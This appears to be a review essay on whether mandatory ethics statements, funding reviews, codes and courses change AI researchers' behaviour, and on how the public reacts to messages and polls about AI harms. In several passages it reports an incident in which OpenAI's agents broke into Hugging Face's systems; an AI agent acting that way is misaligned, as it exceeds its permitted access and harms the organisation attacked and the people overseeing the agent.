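Advocates who try to persuade researchers one at a time, as Arkose did, reach only those who agree to talk. Conferences, funders and universities can reach nearly everyone in the field, because they can require people to consider ethics in order to publish a paper, win a grant or earn a degree.

Such a duty could change people's attitudes, skills or behaviour, but changing one may not change the others. An engineer might finish an ethics course more concerned about biased hiring tools, or able to count the qualified women a model rejects, and still launch the model unchanged. Researchers can measure what people write and say more easily than what they do at work, so there is less evidence about behaviour than about attitudes or skills.

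### A paragraph in every paper

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring a section on "broader impact" in every paper, covering good and bad consequences for society. The section did not count towards the page limit, and reviewers could not reject a paper because of it alone. People with very theoretical work could write that the requirement did not apply.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words. The shortest statements read "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, ran to 4,337 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, and the subject made a large difference:

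| Subject area | Opted out | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 words |

Even among theorists, three quarters wrote a statement, although NeurIPS had told them they didn't have to. Only two of the 100 influential pre-2020 papers that Birhane and colleagues studied mentioned a possible harm, while 80% of the NeurIPS statements contained at least one synonym for "negative" that wasn't negated. Counting words is crude, and the two sets of papers differ, but the rule evidently changed behaviour a little by getting many authors to write about a subject they would otherwise have left out.

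Broader impact statements varied in quality. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of them for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. The most common topic was efficiency (30%), which authors usually presented as a technical benefit. Bias came next (24%), though some authors meant statistical bias rather than unfair treatment. Privacy appeared in 19% and employment in 6%.

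Some authors had clearly thought about their own work. One team warned that its planning algorithm could encourage health services to replace community health workers with automated calls and texts. Others listed only benefits, or wrote that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research". Some said their work had no foreseeable consequences for society, using a sentence copied from the conference's guidance.

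Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, 37 of whom had submitted a paper. Most of those 37 spent less than two hours on the broader impact statement, and more than three quarters believed it played no part in the decision on their paper. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued having to think about broader impact. The survey was open to anyone online, so it probably attracted people with strong feelings either way.

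Some respondents said they did not feel qualified to predict the effects of their research, and 92% said examples would have helped. An author may write an empty sentence because they lack the skill to answer, not because they don't care.

The clearest changes in behaviour came from a separate ethics review that could lead to rejection. Ordinary reviewers could flag a paper, and the conference sent flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that 13 of more than 9,000 submissions reached this stage. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data.

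### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after one year and replaced it in 2021 with a checklist on good research practice. Its organisers said authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. One question on the checklist was whether the authors had discussed possible negative effects on society. That discussion now counted towards the page limit, so even with an extra page, authors had to fit it in alongside their experiments and results.

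The checklist is still compulsory. *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026), a paper on nuclear fusion, includes the checklist's instructions, under which the conference will reject any paper that lacks the checklist before reviewing it. Answering "no" or "not applicable" is generally not a reason for rejection, but authors must add a justification of one or two sentences, which reviewers can see and the conference publishes with the paper. Authors can therefore meet the requirement without discussing any harm.

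ICML requires an impact statement but provides a standard one, reproduced in *Tool-Genesis* (2026), that authors may copy if their paper has only the well-known consequences of machine learning in general. It says that there are many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". This spares thousands of people from writing the same paragraph about misuse, but readers can't tell whether an author who uses it considered the risks and found nothing unusual or never considered them.

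EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, made its authors' checklists public in 2025. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* examines 3,214 of them and concludes that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. That figure seems to combine "no" with "not applicable", because the study mentions only 223 "no" answers to the risk question among 1,809 main-track papers. "Not applicable" may be a fair answer for a paper on a faster way to divide text into words, for example, so the share of authors who dismissed the question without thinking is probably lower than 53%.

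Other results are better evidence of carelessness. Of the authors who answered "no" about risks, 17% left the explanation blank, compared with 3% of those who answered "no" about disclosing their use of AI assistants. In the main track, 281 checklists contained contradictory answers. For example, an author might say they had not used or created any data, code or models, and then say they had documented them.

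Authors may also have an incentive to answer "yes". In an earlier analysis of 10,405 submissions to language-processing conferences, papers with more "yes" answers on a reproducibility checklist were more likely to be accepted. Those papers may have been better, but authors who notice the pattern have a reason to answer "yes".

### Stanford's review before funding

Researchers fill in conference forms after they have finished the research, whereas Stanford's Ethics and Society Review takes place before a project starts. American universities also have institutional review boards, but these protect study participants, and under federal rules they should not consider the long-range effects of applying the findings. A team that trains a hiring model on old records might never need a board's approval.

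Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how the Stanford review works. Applicants for grants from the university's AI institute attach a statement of a page or more that describes the risks to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world, and then explains how the project's design will reduce them. The organisers added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

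The institute first chooses the proposals it wants to fund. At least two members of a panel that includes engineers, philosophers and sociologists then read each proposal. They can approve it or ask the researchers to respond, and the institute releases no money until the review is complete. The panel can also recommend refusing a grant, but the institute makes the final decision.

In one case, six professors wanted to build AI tutors. The panel pointed out that a tutor rewarded for keeping students engaged might learn to concentrate on those who were likely to stay anyway and neglect students from poorer families, who drop out more often. The team promised to test the system on diverse groups, work with experts in educational equity and design it for classrooms with a teacher present. The panel asked less of another team, which was developing sensors to detect stress at work. It worried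 about employers spying on their staff, but accepted a promise to explain the system's privacy protections in every paper.

The review covered 41 proposals in its first year. The panel asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported all 41. Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the leaders of the small projects. Researchers from 23 projects replied, and 58% of respondents said the process had influenced their design. If the process influenced none of the projects that didn't reply, the share for all 35 small projects would be about 38%.

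In interviews with researchers from 15 of the projects, four people named a specific change they had made. One had made privacy the main subject of the research. Six others were too early in their work to name a change but expected some effect.

These results are encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, and nobody recorded the researchers' attitudes beforehand. A few had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. Bernstein and colleagues had also designed the process they were evaluating, although they brought in outsiders to do the interviews.

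The review seems to have given applicants expert advice more than it taught them to assess their own projects. For 26 of the 35 small projects, panel members raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned. Interviewees wanted more help finding such risks themselves, and a medical researcher complained that the panel had not helped them judge whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

The organisers have since added more specific questions to the form, such as whose interests a project leaves out. Stanford HAI (2024) reports that by late 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million. Bias came up in 80% of projects, compared with 24% of the NeurIPS statements that Nanayakkara and colleagues read. Stanford's projects may be closer to practical use, but asking specific questions early probably helps too.

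One project shows the review at its best. A team planning a tool to predict which new chemicals would be toxic realised from the examples on the form that somebody could use it to design poisons. The panel asked for stronger precautions. The researchers consulted government officials, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and went back to the panel for more advice, though nobody required them to.

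This kind of attention takes a lot of time. Stanford reviewed 160 proposals in about five years, while NeurIPS received more than 9,000 papers in 2020 alone. A larger trial may come from the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American research. Social Science Space reports that a 2022 law requires the foundation to include ethical, social, safety and security considerations when it assesses grant proposals. The Stanford group advised it to add one or two suitable reviewers to its existing panels instead of building a separate process. The foundation's applicants already have to describe how their work might benefit society, so they are used to presenting impact as a selling point.

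### Does reading a code of ethics change decisions?

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing professionals, has a code of ethics that tells its members to avoid harm and contribute to society. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code affects the choices people make.

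Murphy-Hill's team gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short ethical scenarios and asked what they would do. Participants who first received a code of ethics and were explicitly told to consider it did not answer significantly differently from the others. In a university press release (NC State, 2018), Murphy-Hill said the team was "unable to find any effect" of the code on developers' decisions.

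With 168 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect. It also measured what people said they would do in imaginary situations, without a manager or a deadline. At work, a code might help by giving an engineer who already objects to something a document to cite, which the experiment did not test. But the result is strong evidence against the idea that developers make bad decisions because they haven't been shown the rules.

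News stories may do more. In the same data, people who had heard of a real case of an unethical practice were less likely to say they would engage in it. It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a website that summarises research for programmers, cautions that this sample was very small. People who follow such stories may also have already cared more about ethics. Researchers could test whether the stories themselves have an effect by showing one to a randomly chosen half of the participants.

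### Courses and learning at work

Many future engineers hear little about ethics while they learn to build AI. *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job* (Madaio, Kapania and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of nearly 200 university courses on AI and machine learning. Only 12% of the syllabi mentioned an ethical topic, usually in the last few weeks "as time allows", so students could reasonably conclude that the subject was optional.

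Some universities have added short ethics modules to ordinary computer science courses. Diane Horton and colleagues at the University of Toronto, among others, have evaluated these modules by asking students about their interest in ethics and their confidence in dealing with ethical problems. Higher ratings at the end of term are evidence of a change in attitude, but they don't show that a student could find the fault in a biased model, since people can become more confident without becoming more competent. A teacher could measure that skill by giving students such a model to test. To see whether the effect lasts, researchers would have to repeat the exercise after the students had started work. This is feasible, since Erin Cech questioned engineering students again after they had graduated.

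Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei (2021) argue in *You Can't Sit With Us* that many ethics courses wrongly teach students to see themselves as "ethical unicorns", experts who can solve both the technical and the social problem alone. They reviewed more than 100 syllabuses for AI ethics courses, along with research on how universities teach computer science. Computer scientists teach most technology ethics courses, and Raji and colleagues argue that students learn this lesson because the courses leave out what other disciplines know.

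An official inquiry blamed the engineer Theodore Cooper for the 1907 collapse of the Quebec Bridge, but a later analysis traced the disaster partly to confused contracts that left it unclear who was responsible for what. Similarly, salespeople and executives often make the decisions that lead an AI system to cause harm, sometimes without telling the engineers what it will be used for. An ethics course that only teaches engineers to act conscientiously would not fix this.

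Raji and colleagues also say that lessons in individual morality have made no noticeable difference to how students later work. Their review can't establish that, because it examined syllabuses, which don't show what students learned or did. Their argument also doesn't rule out a modest course, even one taught by a computer scientist, that gives engineers the useful skill of knowing when to consult a sociologist or a lawyer.

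Madaio and colleagues interviewed 16 people who build AI products and 24 who create training for them. Few had learned about ethics in computer science courses. Some employers required training, but most participants had taught themselves at work by searching company websites, reading books or following academics on Twitter.

Searching for AI ethics training works badly for beginners. An employee at one company said it had used the terms "fairness", "human-centered" machine learning and "responsible AI" at different times, so a newcomer might not know what to search for. The training employees did find often taught them how to run a software tool or comply with a company procedure. Many wanted to learn more about how their products could affect people, but this interest could conflict with their employers' priorities.

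Madaio and colleagues interviewed only people who already had some experience with responsible AI or with teaching it. Engineers who have never looked for material on responsible AI have presumably learned less. Voluntary training therefore misses the people most likely to dismiss a concern, which is the best argument for making some of it compulsory.

### Boilerplate, resentment and slow change

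Critics of compulsory ethics expect it to produce boilerplate and resentment. They are clearly right about the boilerplate. In 2020 a researcher told Abuhamad and Rheault that impact statements would "become pro forma with time", and ICML has since provided standard wording for them. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) finds that researchers in that field often omit the statements or write them without engaging with the ethics of their work. It argues that long checklists like the one at NeurIPS teach researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy.

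The evidence on whether researchers resent ethics review is mixed. Michael Bernstein says in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A* that he had expected researchers to complain about red tape, but everyone who answered the Stanford survey was willing to go through the review again. However, 37% of those whom the panel had not asked for a response would do it only if they had to. Everyone who had been through the extra round of responding to the panel would do it voluntarily, so the researchers who did more work did not resent the review more.

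One explanation is that the panel responded to researchers. For example, it asked an earth scientist how the team would share its findings on sea level with nearby Indigenous communities. The scientist replied that living near an ice sheet doesn't make sea level a bigger problem in the way the question assumed, and the panel accepted this. The scientist said that if the panel had insisted on an answer for the form, the team would have been "servicing a bureaucratic process". NeurIPS authors, by contrast, mostly believed that their statements made no difference.

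Defenders of these requirements reply that norms change slowly. Ashurst and colleagues argue that one year was too short to judge the NeurIPS statements, because a field needs time to develop good examples, guidance and incentives. This is plausible, but people could use the same argument to defend any requirement indefinitely unless someone specifies what progress would look like. Conferences could ask the same question every year and check whether the share of specific, well-reasoned answers rises. EMNLP has made such a comparison possible by publishing its checklists, while NeurIPS made it harder by abolishing the separate section.

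For now, both sides can cite the same figures. If about half of EMNLP's authors did not discuss any risks in 2025, the requirements had fallen well short after five years. But if hardly any authors would have discussed risks in 2015, the requirements may have helped. Their effect also depends on which norm authors learn, and those who see ICML's stock sentence in paper after paper learn that it is normal to have nothing to say.

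Conferences could get more from the time that authors and reviewers already spend. They could excuse most theoretical papers and have ethics reviewers read more of the papers on hiring, medicine or surveillance, where a refusal or a request for changes could prevent real harm. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* suggests collecting the statements a week before the main deadline, so that authors don't write them in the last hour, and showing authors good examples from earlier years. Nearly all of Abuhamad and Rheault's respondents had asked for such examples in 2020.

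## Why does the public discount AI harms, and which messages change that?

Conferences and universities can require researchers to consider the harm AI might do, but the public can ignore warnings. Most Americans tell pollsters they worry about AI, though this general worry doesn't guarantee that they will react to a particular harm. Psychologists have found that people judge the same injustice differently when a machine causes it.

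### Less anger without a culprit

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues asked Americans to read about a fictional company that hired almost no women as software engineers. An audit had traced the problem to the first stage of hiring, where women's applications received fewer stars than men's. The researchers told a random subset of participants that a human resources specialist had awarded the stars, and told the rest that an algorithm had.

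Among 770 participants, outrage averaged 73 out of 100 when the specialist discriminated and 61 when the algorithm did. Participants also rated the algorithm as less prejudiced than the specialist (59 against 75), and this difference statistically accounted for the whole gap in outrage. Someone who marks women down may dislike them, but few people think software dislikes women. The gap in outrage was modest (0.42 standard deviations), and it was smaller (0.26) in a sample of 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population.

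If motive matters, people should get angrier when they learn that prejudiced people built the algorithm. In another experiment, with 783 participants, outrage on a seven-point scale averaged 5.85 for a human and 5.52 for an algorithm with unknown programmers. It rose to 5.83 when the programmers worked for a company known for treating women badly, and fell to 4.96 when they worked for a company founded by women that treated everyone equally. Describing an algorithm as humanlike, with tastes and opinions of its own, made people think it was more prejudiced but did not make them angrier, which suggests that people need a human to be angry at.

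This makes anger a poor measure of harm, because the rejected women lost the same jobs in every version. Advocates could get a stronger reaction by finding a sexist programmer, but often there isn't one. For example, the hospital algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were could have been built without anyone disliking them.

Knowing about AI didn't remove the effect. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, outrage averaged 6.60 out of 7 at the human and 6.16 at the algorithm, and the gap was wider among people who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly. Those people may have been quicker to think of the training data than of anyone's motives. Although less outraged, the employees who read about the algorithm were not significantly less likely to want an audit, a public apology or an effort to hire more women.

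An organisation does not necessarily escape blame by using an algorithm. When Bigman and colleagues asked 458 people about the company instead of the discriminatory act, participants were about as outraged after discrimination by an algorithm (65) as after discrimination by a person (60). Before they heard about any discrimination, they were already angrier with the company that used an algorithm. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,483 people in the Netherlands held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a person, but less responsible when the public body had bought the algorithm from somebody else. Advocates therefore have good reason to name the organisation that chose to use a system, especially when it can point to a supplier.

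### Why machines seem objective

Participants who read about the invented company also rated how objective each decision-maker was. They gave the algorithm 51 out of 100 and the specialist 25, although both had treated women the same way. This gap, 1.04 standard deviations, was much larger than the gap in outrage. *Human cognitive biases present in Artificial Intelligence* cites several earlier studies in which people considered algorithms more neutral and rational than humans.

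*Ruled by robots* (2024), however, summarises research in which people were willing to give algorithms analytical tasks, reluctant to give them social ones, and especially averse to letting them make moral decisions. Screening job applications can look analytical or social. Participants in one of the hiring experiments thought it less acceptable for an algorithm to screen résumés than for a person to (57 against 73). Someone can therefore dislike a company's use of a hiring algorithm and still assume that the algorithm rejected a particular woman for sound reasons.

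People may also fail to notice when a biased system changes their own judgement. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants said an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, but the biased algorithm had increased their bias by as much as the accurate one had increased their accuracy.

### Harm that happens to other people

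People may accept that AI does harm but expect it to harm someone else. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to focus groups of liberals and conservatives, who recorded their reactions on dials as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports that the claim that AI is making people dumber got a weak response because people who used AI didn't think this was true of themselves, though they did worry about its effects on children.

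An experiment on AI's energy use had a similar result. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave some of their 2,142 American participants a short text about how much electricity AI consumes. On a scale from −100 to 100, the text lowered expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, but expectations of its effect on participants' own lives and own work fell by only about 5.7 points each. The two smaller effects were less reliable because they depended on adjusting for participants' characteristics.

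Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, tested whether making a danger feel closer changes what people want done about it. Their program asks participants about their lives, invents an event that affects them, and suggests phrases while they write the story. In one experiment, 1,007 people took part and the event was a 14-month wait for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 people, it was a cyberattack on satellites. Control groups either read a fixed story or used the same program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the effects of the personal stories in standard deviations:

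| Outcome | Topic | Compared with a fixed story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the danger felt | Science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| | Satellites | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy | Science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| | Satellites | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Both dangers felt closer, but only the satellite stories changed policy views much. Personal stories about science funding had almost no effect on the policy views of people who already knew the subject. Judging by the figures, the fixed stories also did little. People who read the fixed satellite story supported the policy only about 0.13 standard deviations more than people who had written about something unrelated, and the fixed science funding story had no visible benefit. That story described a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment, so it differed from the personal stories in more than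 who it was about.

Neither experiment concerned harm from AI or compared a story with statistics, so advocates can't tell from them whether the public would respond more to a story about one rejected applicant or to the error rate for all women. The method also needs care, because the program could make a very unlikely event feel just as close as a likely one.

### Seeing one's own bias in a machine

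People don't always assume that algorithms are objective. In nine experiments for *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024), Begum Celiktutan, Romain Cadario and a colleague asked people to rate Uber drivers or Airbnb listings. Participants saw relevant information, such as star ratings, along with details that might bias them, such as a driver's photograph or a host's name that suggested the host was Black or White. The researchers then showed them a summary of either their own ratings or those of an algorithm trained on their ratings, and asked how much the potentially biasing details had influenced the ratings.

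In Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, one of the researchers explains that people saw more bias in ratings attributed to an algorithm than in their own, even when the "algorithm's" ratings were really theirs. People judging themselves remember what they were thinking and find no prejudice there, but they can judge an algorithm only by the pattern of its decisions, as they would another person.

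This is compatible with the findings on outrage, because Bigman and colleagues compared an algorithm with another person, whereas these researchers compared it with the participants themselves, and because recognising bias is different from being angry about it. In the last experiment, participants could change the ratings, and they were more likely to do so when they believed an algorithm had produced them. Their corrections made the ratings less biased.

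A company could use this by training a simple model on its recruiters' past choices and showing the recruiters what the model learned. They might accept criticism of the model that they would reject if it were aimed at them. But they might also blame the software and keep choosing as before. The experiment can't rule this out, because it measured corrections to old ratings, not the fairness of new ones.

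### Jobs and children, or extinction?

Several campaign groups have tried to find out which harms get the strongest reaction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The team, which includes campaigners who want stronger AI rules, suggests this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience to connect with an AI takeover.

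A believable message that doesn't frighten people can still do badly if they think other problems matter more. In a poll taken after the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that the most common reason for disagreeing, given by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other priorities mattered more. A more vivid description of extinction wouldn't necessarily answer that objection.

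The focus groups suggest that plausibility matters too. In the first round, Engagious backed its warnings of catastrophe by citing the heads of AI companies, which worked fairly well with liberals but not with conservatives. Before the second round, the details of OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face became public, and Engagious cited the incident instead. Most participants hadn't heard of it. Many were horrified, and the catastrophic risks no longer seemed far-fetched to them. This suggests that fear of death isn't the main obstacle, since a frightening example should then have made participants more dismissive.

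Engagious recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and privacy, then describing the Hugging Face incident, raising future dangers, and finally proposing remedies. This order is a sensible hypothesis, but the firm didn't test it by randomly assigning people to hear the parts in different orders. It also changed other things between rounds, such as replacing the claim about people getting dumber with one about AI being dehumanising. Advocates don't have to avoid talking about catastrophe to protect concern about present harms, since Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that one displaces the other.

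Another common weakness is asking people whether a message changed their minds. In a pilot study Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after about three minutes with educational material. People who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for. Comparing their concern with that of a randomly chosen group who read something else would avoid some of this problem.

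### Messengers and remedies

Brodeur and colleagues randomly attributed texts about AI's environmental effects to either a scientist or a journalist, and separately varied whether the text was positive or negative. The content mattered far more than the source. A negative text lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 29 points on a 200-point scale, while the messenger significantly affected only one outcome, a preference about fridges.

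A scientist and a journalist are both outsiders reporting on AI, so this doesn't show that messengers never matter. The conservatives in the focus groups were unmoved by technology executives, and voters may react more strongly to a politician they dislike. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey that showed voters quotations from well-known people, including Sam Altman, without naming them. Omitting the names was a good way to compare the messages, but it deliberately left out the effect of the speaker.

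Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented politician's statement about automation and AI that was pessimistic, optimistic or balanced. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But each statement also promised matching policies, so it's unclear how much the warning alone contributed.

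In the focus groups, conservatives were more receptive to specific measures, such as a "kill switch" or a duty to report incidents, than to "more regulation" in general. Participants in the first round supported the proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Advocates of a particular safeguard may therefore not need to convince people of the extinction risk first. Some liberals doubted whether the government would enforce the rules competently.

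### How a poll question can create a majority

Advocacy groups also use polls to show politicians that the public is on their side. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely American voters from online panels on 10 and 11 June. The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and between 59% and 78% of voters chose or supported it. The questions differed in the policies they described as well as in their wording, so the 19-point range isn't purely a wording effect.

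The alternatives that the institute offered had a larger effect:

| Proposal | Alternative offered | Support for the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ban AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% |
| Ban AI more powerful than today's | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |
| Ban local data centres | Data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% |
| Ban local data centres | Data centres with AI guardrails | 38% |

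A campaigner and an opponent could truthfully cite different figures, 63% and 21%, for the share of voters who preferred a ban on more powerful AI. The institute reasonably concludes that many voters were objecting to having no rules more than they were asking for a ban.

Some of its other questions were easier to agree with. For example, 86% wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, but respondents were asked only whether they agreed and weren't told how the switch would work. People can also find arguments on both sides of an issue convincing. When the University of Maryland asked people about a treaty against autonomous weapons, 60–64% found each argument against it convincing, and 74–81% found each argument for it convincing. At least a third must have been convinced by arguments on both sides.

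The AI Policy Institute wrote its own questionnaire, and its results have a political use. In the institute's *New Polling* (2026), Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network calls them "our polling" and cites them to demand legislation. The institute points to a 2023 check in which the polling company YouGov repeated some of its questions and got similar answers. This is good evidence that the institute's online panels are sound, but YouGov used identical wording, so the check couldn't reveal a slanted question.

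Sponsorship can also affect what a report emphasises. *The AI Safety Majority* says in one heading that every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but elsewhere it reports Republican support of 61% for government-led safety standards and 49% for coordinating standards with allies.

Still, other polls support the institute's finding that more voters were mainly concerned about AI (56%) than mainly excited (18%). Pew's poll that month also found far more concern than excitement. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April poll of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, in which a majority supported stricter regulation even when told that the United States might lose its lead to China.

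A differently worded question can make the same public look evenly divided. In March, Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 people whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about AI's future development; 44% said optimistic and 41% said pessimistic. Someone can be concerned about the risks and still expect things to turn out well. Anyone quoting a poll about AI should give the question and the answer options along with the percentage.

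### Does protest against "AI" help AI companies?

The word "AI" may itself be a problem. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that protesters who attack AI as one thing strengthen the companies they oppose. They note that the word covers chatbots, small statistical models, data centres and imaginary superintelligences, which have little in common. Speaking of these as a single, increasingly independent force repeats the companies' own story about how powerful their products are. A product that might destroy civilisation sounds valuable to investors. It also seems to need special rules, which large companies can afford to follow more easily than small ones.

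Luccioni and LaCroix think this way of talking hides the people who make decisions. After the attack on Hugging Face, for instance, talk of "rogue" agents made OpenAI's security failure look like a quirk of the technology instead of an ordinary matter of corporate responsibility. The single word "AI" also lets companies claim credit for what other kinds of model do. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has said that people who want a sustainable future should "lean into AI". But the models most useful for climate research are mostly small, whereas large language models are driving the construction of new data centres.

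Luccioni and LaCroix recommend being specific about AI harms. For example, someone who objects to pollution from the gas turbines at xAI's Colossus 1 data centre can name the company, the machine and the people who breathe the fumes. They also want governments to apply existing laws on negligence and consumer protection, write new, narrower ones, and teach people how different systems work.

The experiment by Brodeur and colleagues supports part of this argument. Their positive text was about saving energy in buildings, yet it made people more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, which suggests that people put very different technologies into one category. But their negative text, which criticised AI more generally, increased support for regulating AI companies by 5.4 points and reduced people's intention to use AI by 9.3 points on the same 200-point scale. If general criticism mainly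 advertised AI, the opposite should have happened. However, the text was about electricity, not extinction, and the experiment couldn't measure how investors react.

Critics of the argument can also reply that a broad word helps people with different complaints work together. A parent worried about chatbots and a neighbour of a data centre may have no other cause in common. A warning can also be true even if it makes a product sound powerful. OpenAI's agents did break into another company's systems, and a protester who refused to mention this for fear of flattering OpenAI would leave out good evidence.

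Luccioni and LaCroix go too far when they say that policy to govern AI will "systematically (and necessarily) fail" if "AI" isn't a unified class of technologies. A law can impose a precise duty even if its title is vague. They themselves credit the European Union's AI Act with requiring companies to mark AI-generated content, and say that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted watermarks in response.

Teaching people more about AI might also have mixed results. Luccioni and LaCroix cite early studies in which people who understood AI better felt less anxious. But the Norwegian employees who said they knew most about AI were the least outraged when an algorithm discriminated. It's worth testing whether lessons reduce concern about real harms along with exaggerated fears.

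### From opinions to actions

Few message tests measure whether people act, but Battiston and colleagues did. They offered participants a choice of three petitions on Change.org. About 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% of the sample did so when they reached the link at the end of the survey. Stated intentions clearly overstate what people will do. The 3% probably understates concern, though, because even people who care may not want to put their names on a public website.

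Changing opinions didn't reliably produce action either. The balanced statement made people more likely to want political intervention, but people who read it or the optimistic statement were about 3 percentage points less willing to sign a petition.

The evidence on purchases and use comes from what people said they would do. Brodeur and colleagues found that the negative text reduced people's intention to use AI but didn't significantly change their preference between an ordinary thermostat and one with AI. Too few participants had paid subscriptions to show whether the text made people want to cancel. The researchers didn't check what anyone later bought or used, but they could ask volunteers to share their chatbot usage records for a month after reading a randomly chosen message.

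None of these experiments measured votes or checked months later whether people still held their new views. Election results can't show what effect the messages had, because many other things affected the same races. Researchers could send different messages to randomly chosen voters and use public records to see who voted, though these records don't show whom they voted for.

These experiments don't cover purchases by employers, which matter most for a harm such as biased hiring. A researcher could send each manager who buys hiring software a rejected applicant's story, a table of error rates or a neutral message, then count how many in each group ask their supplier for an audit.
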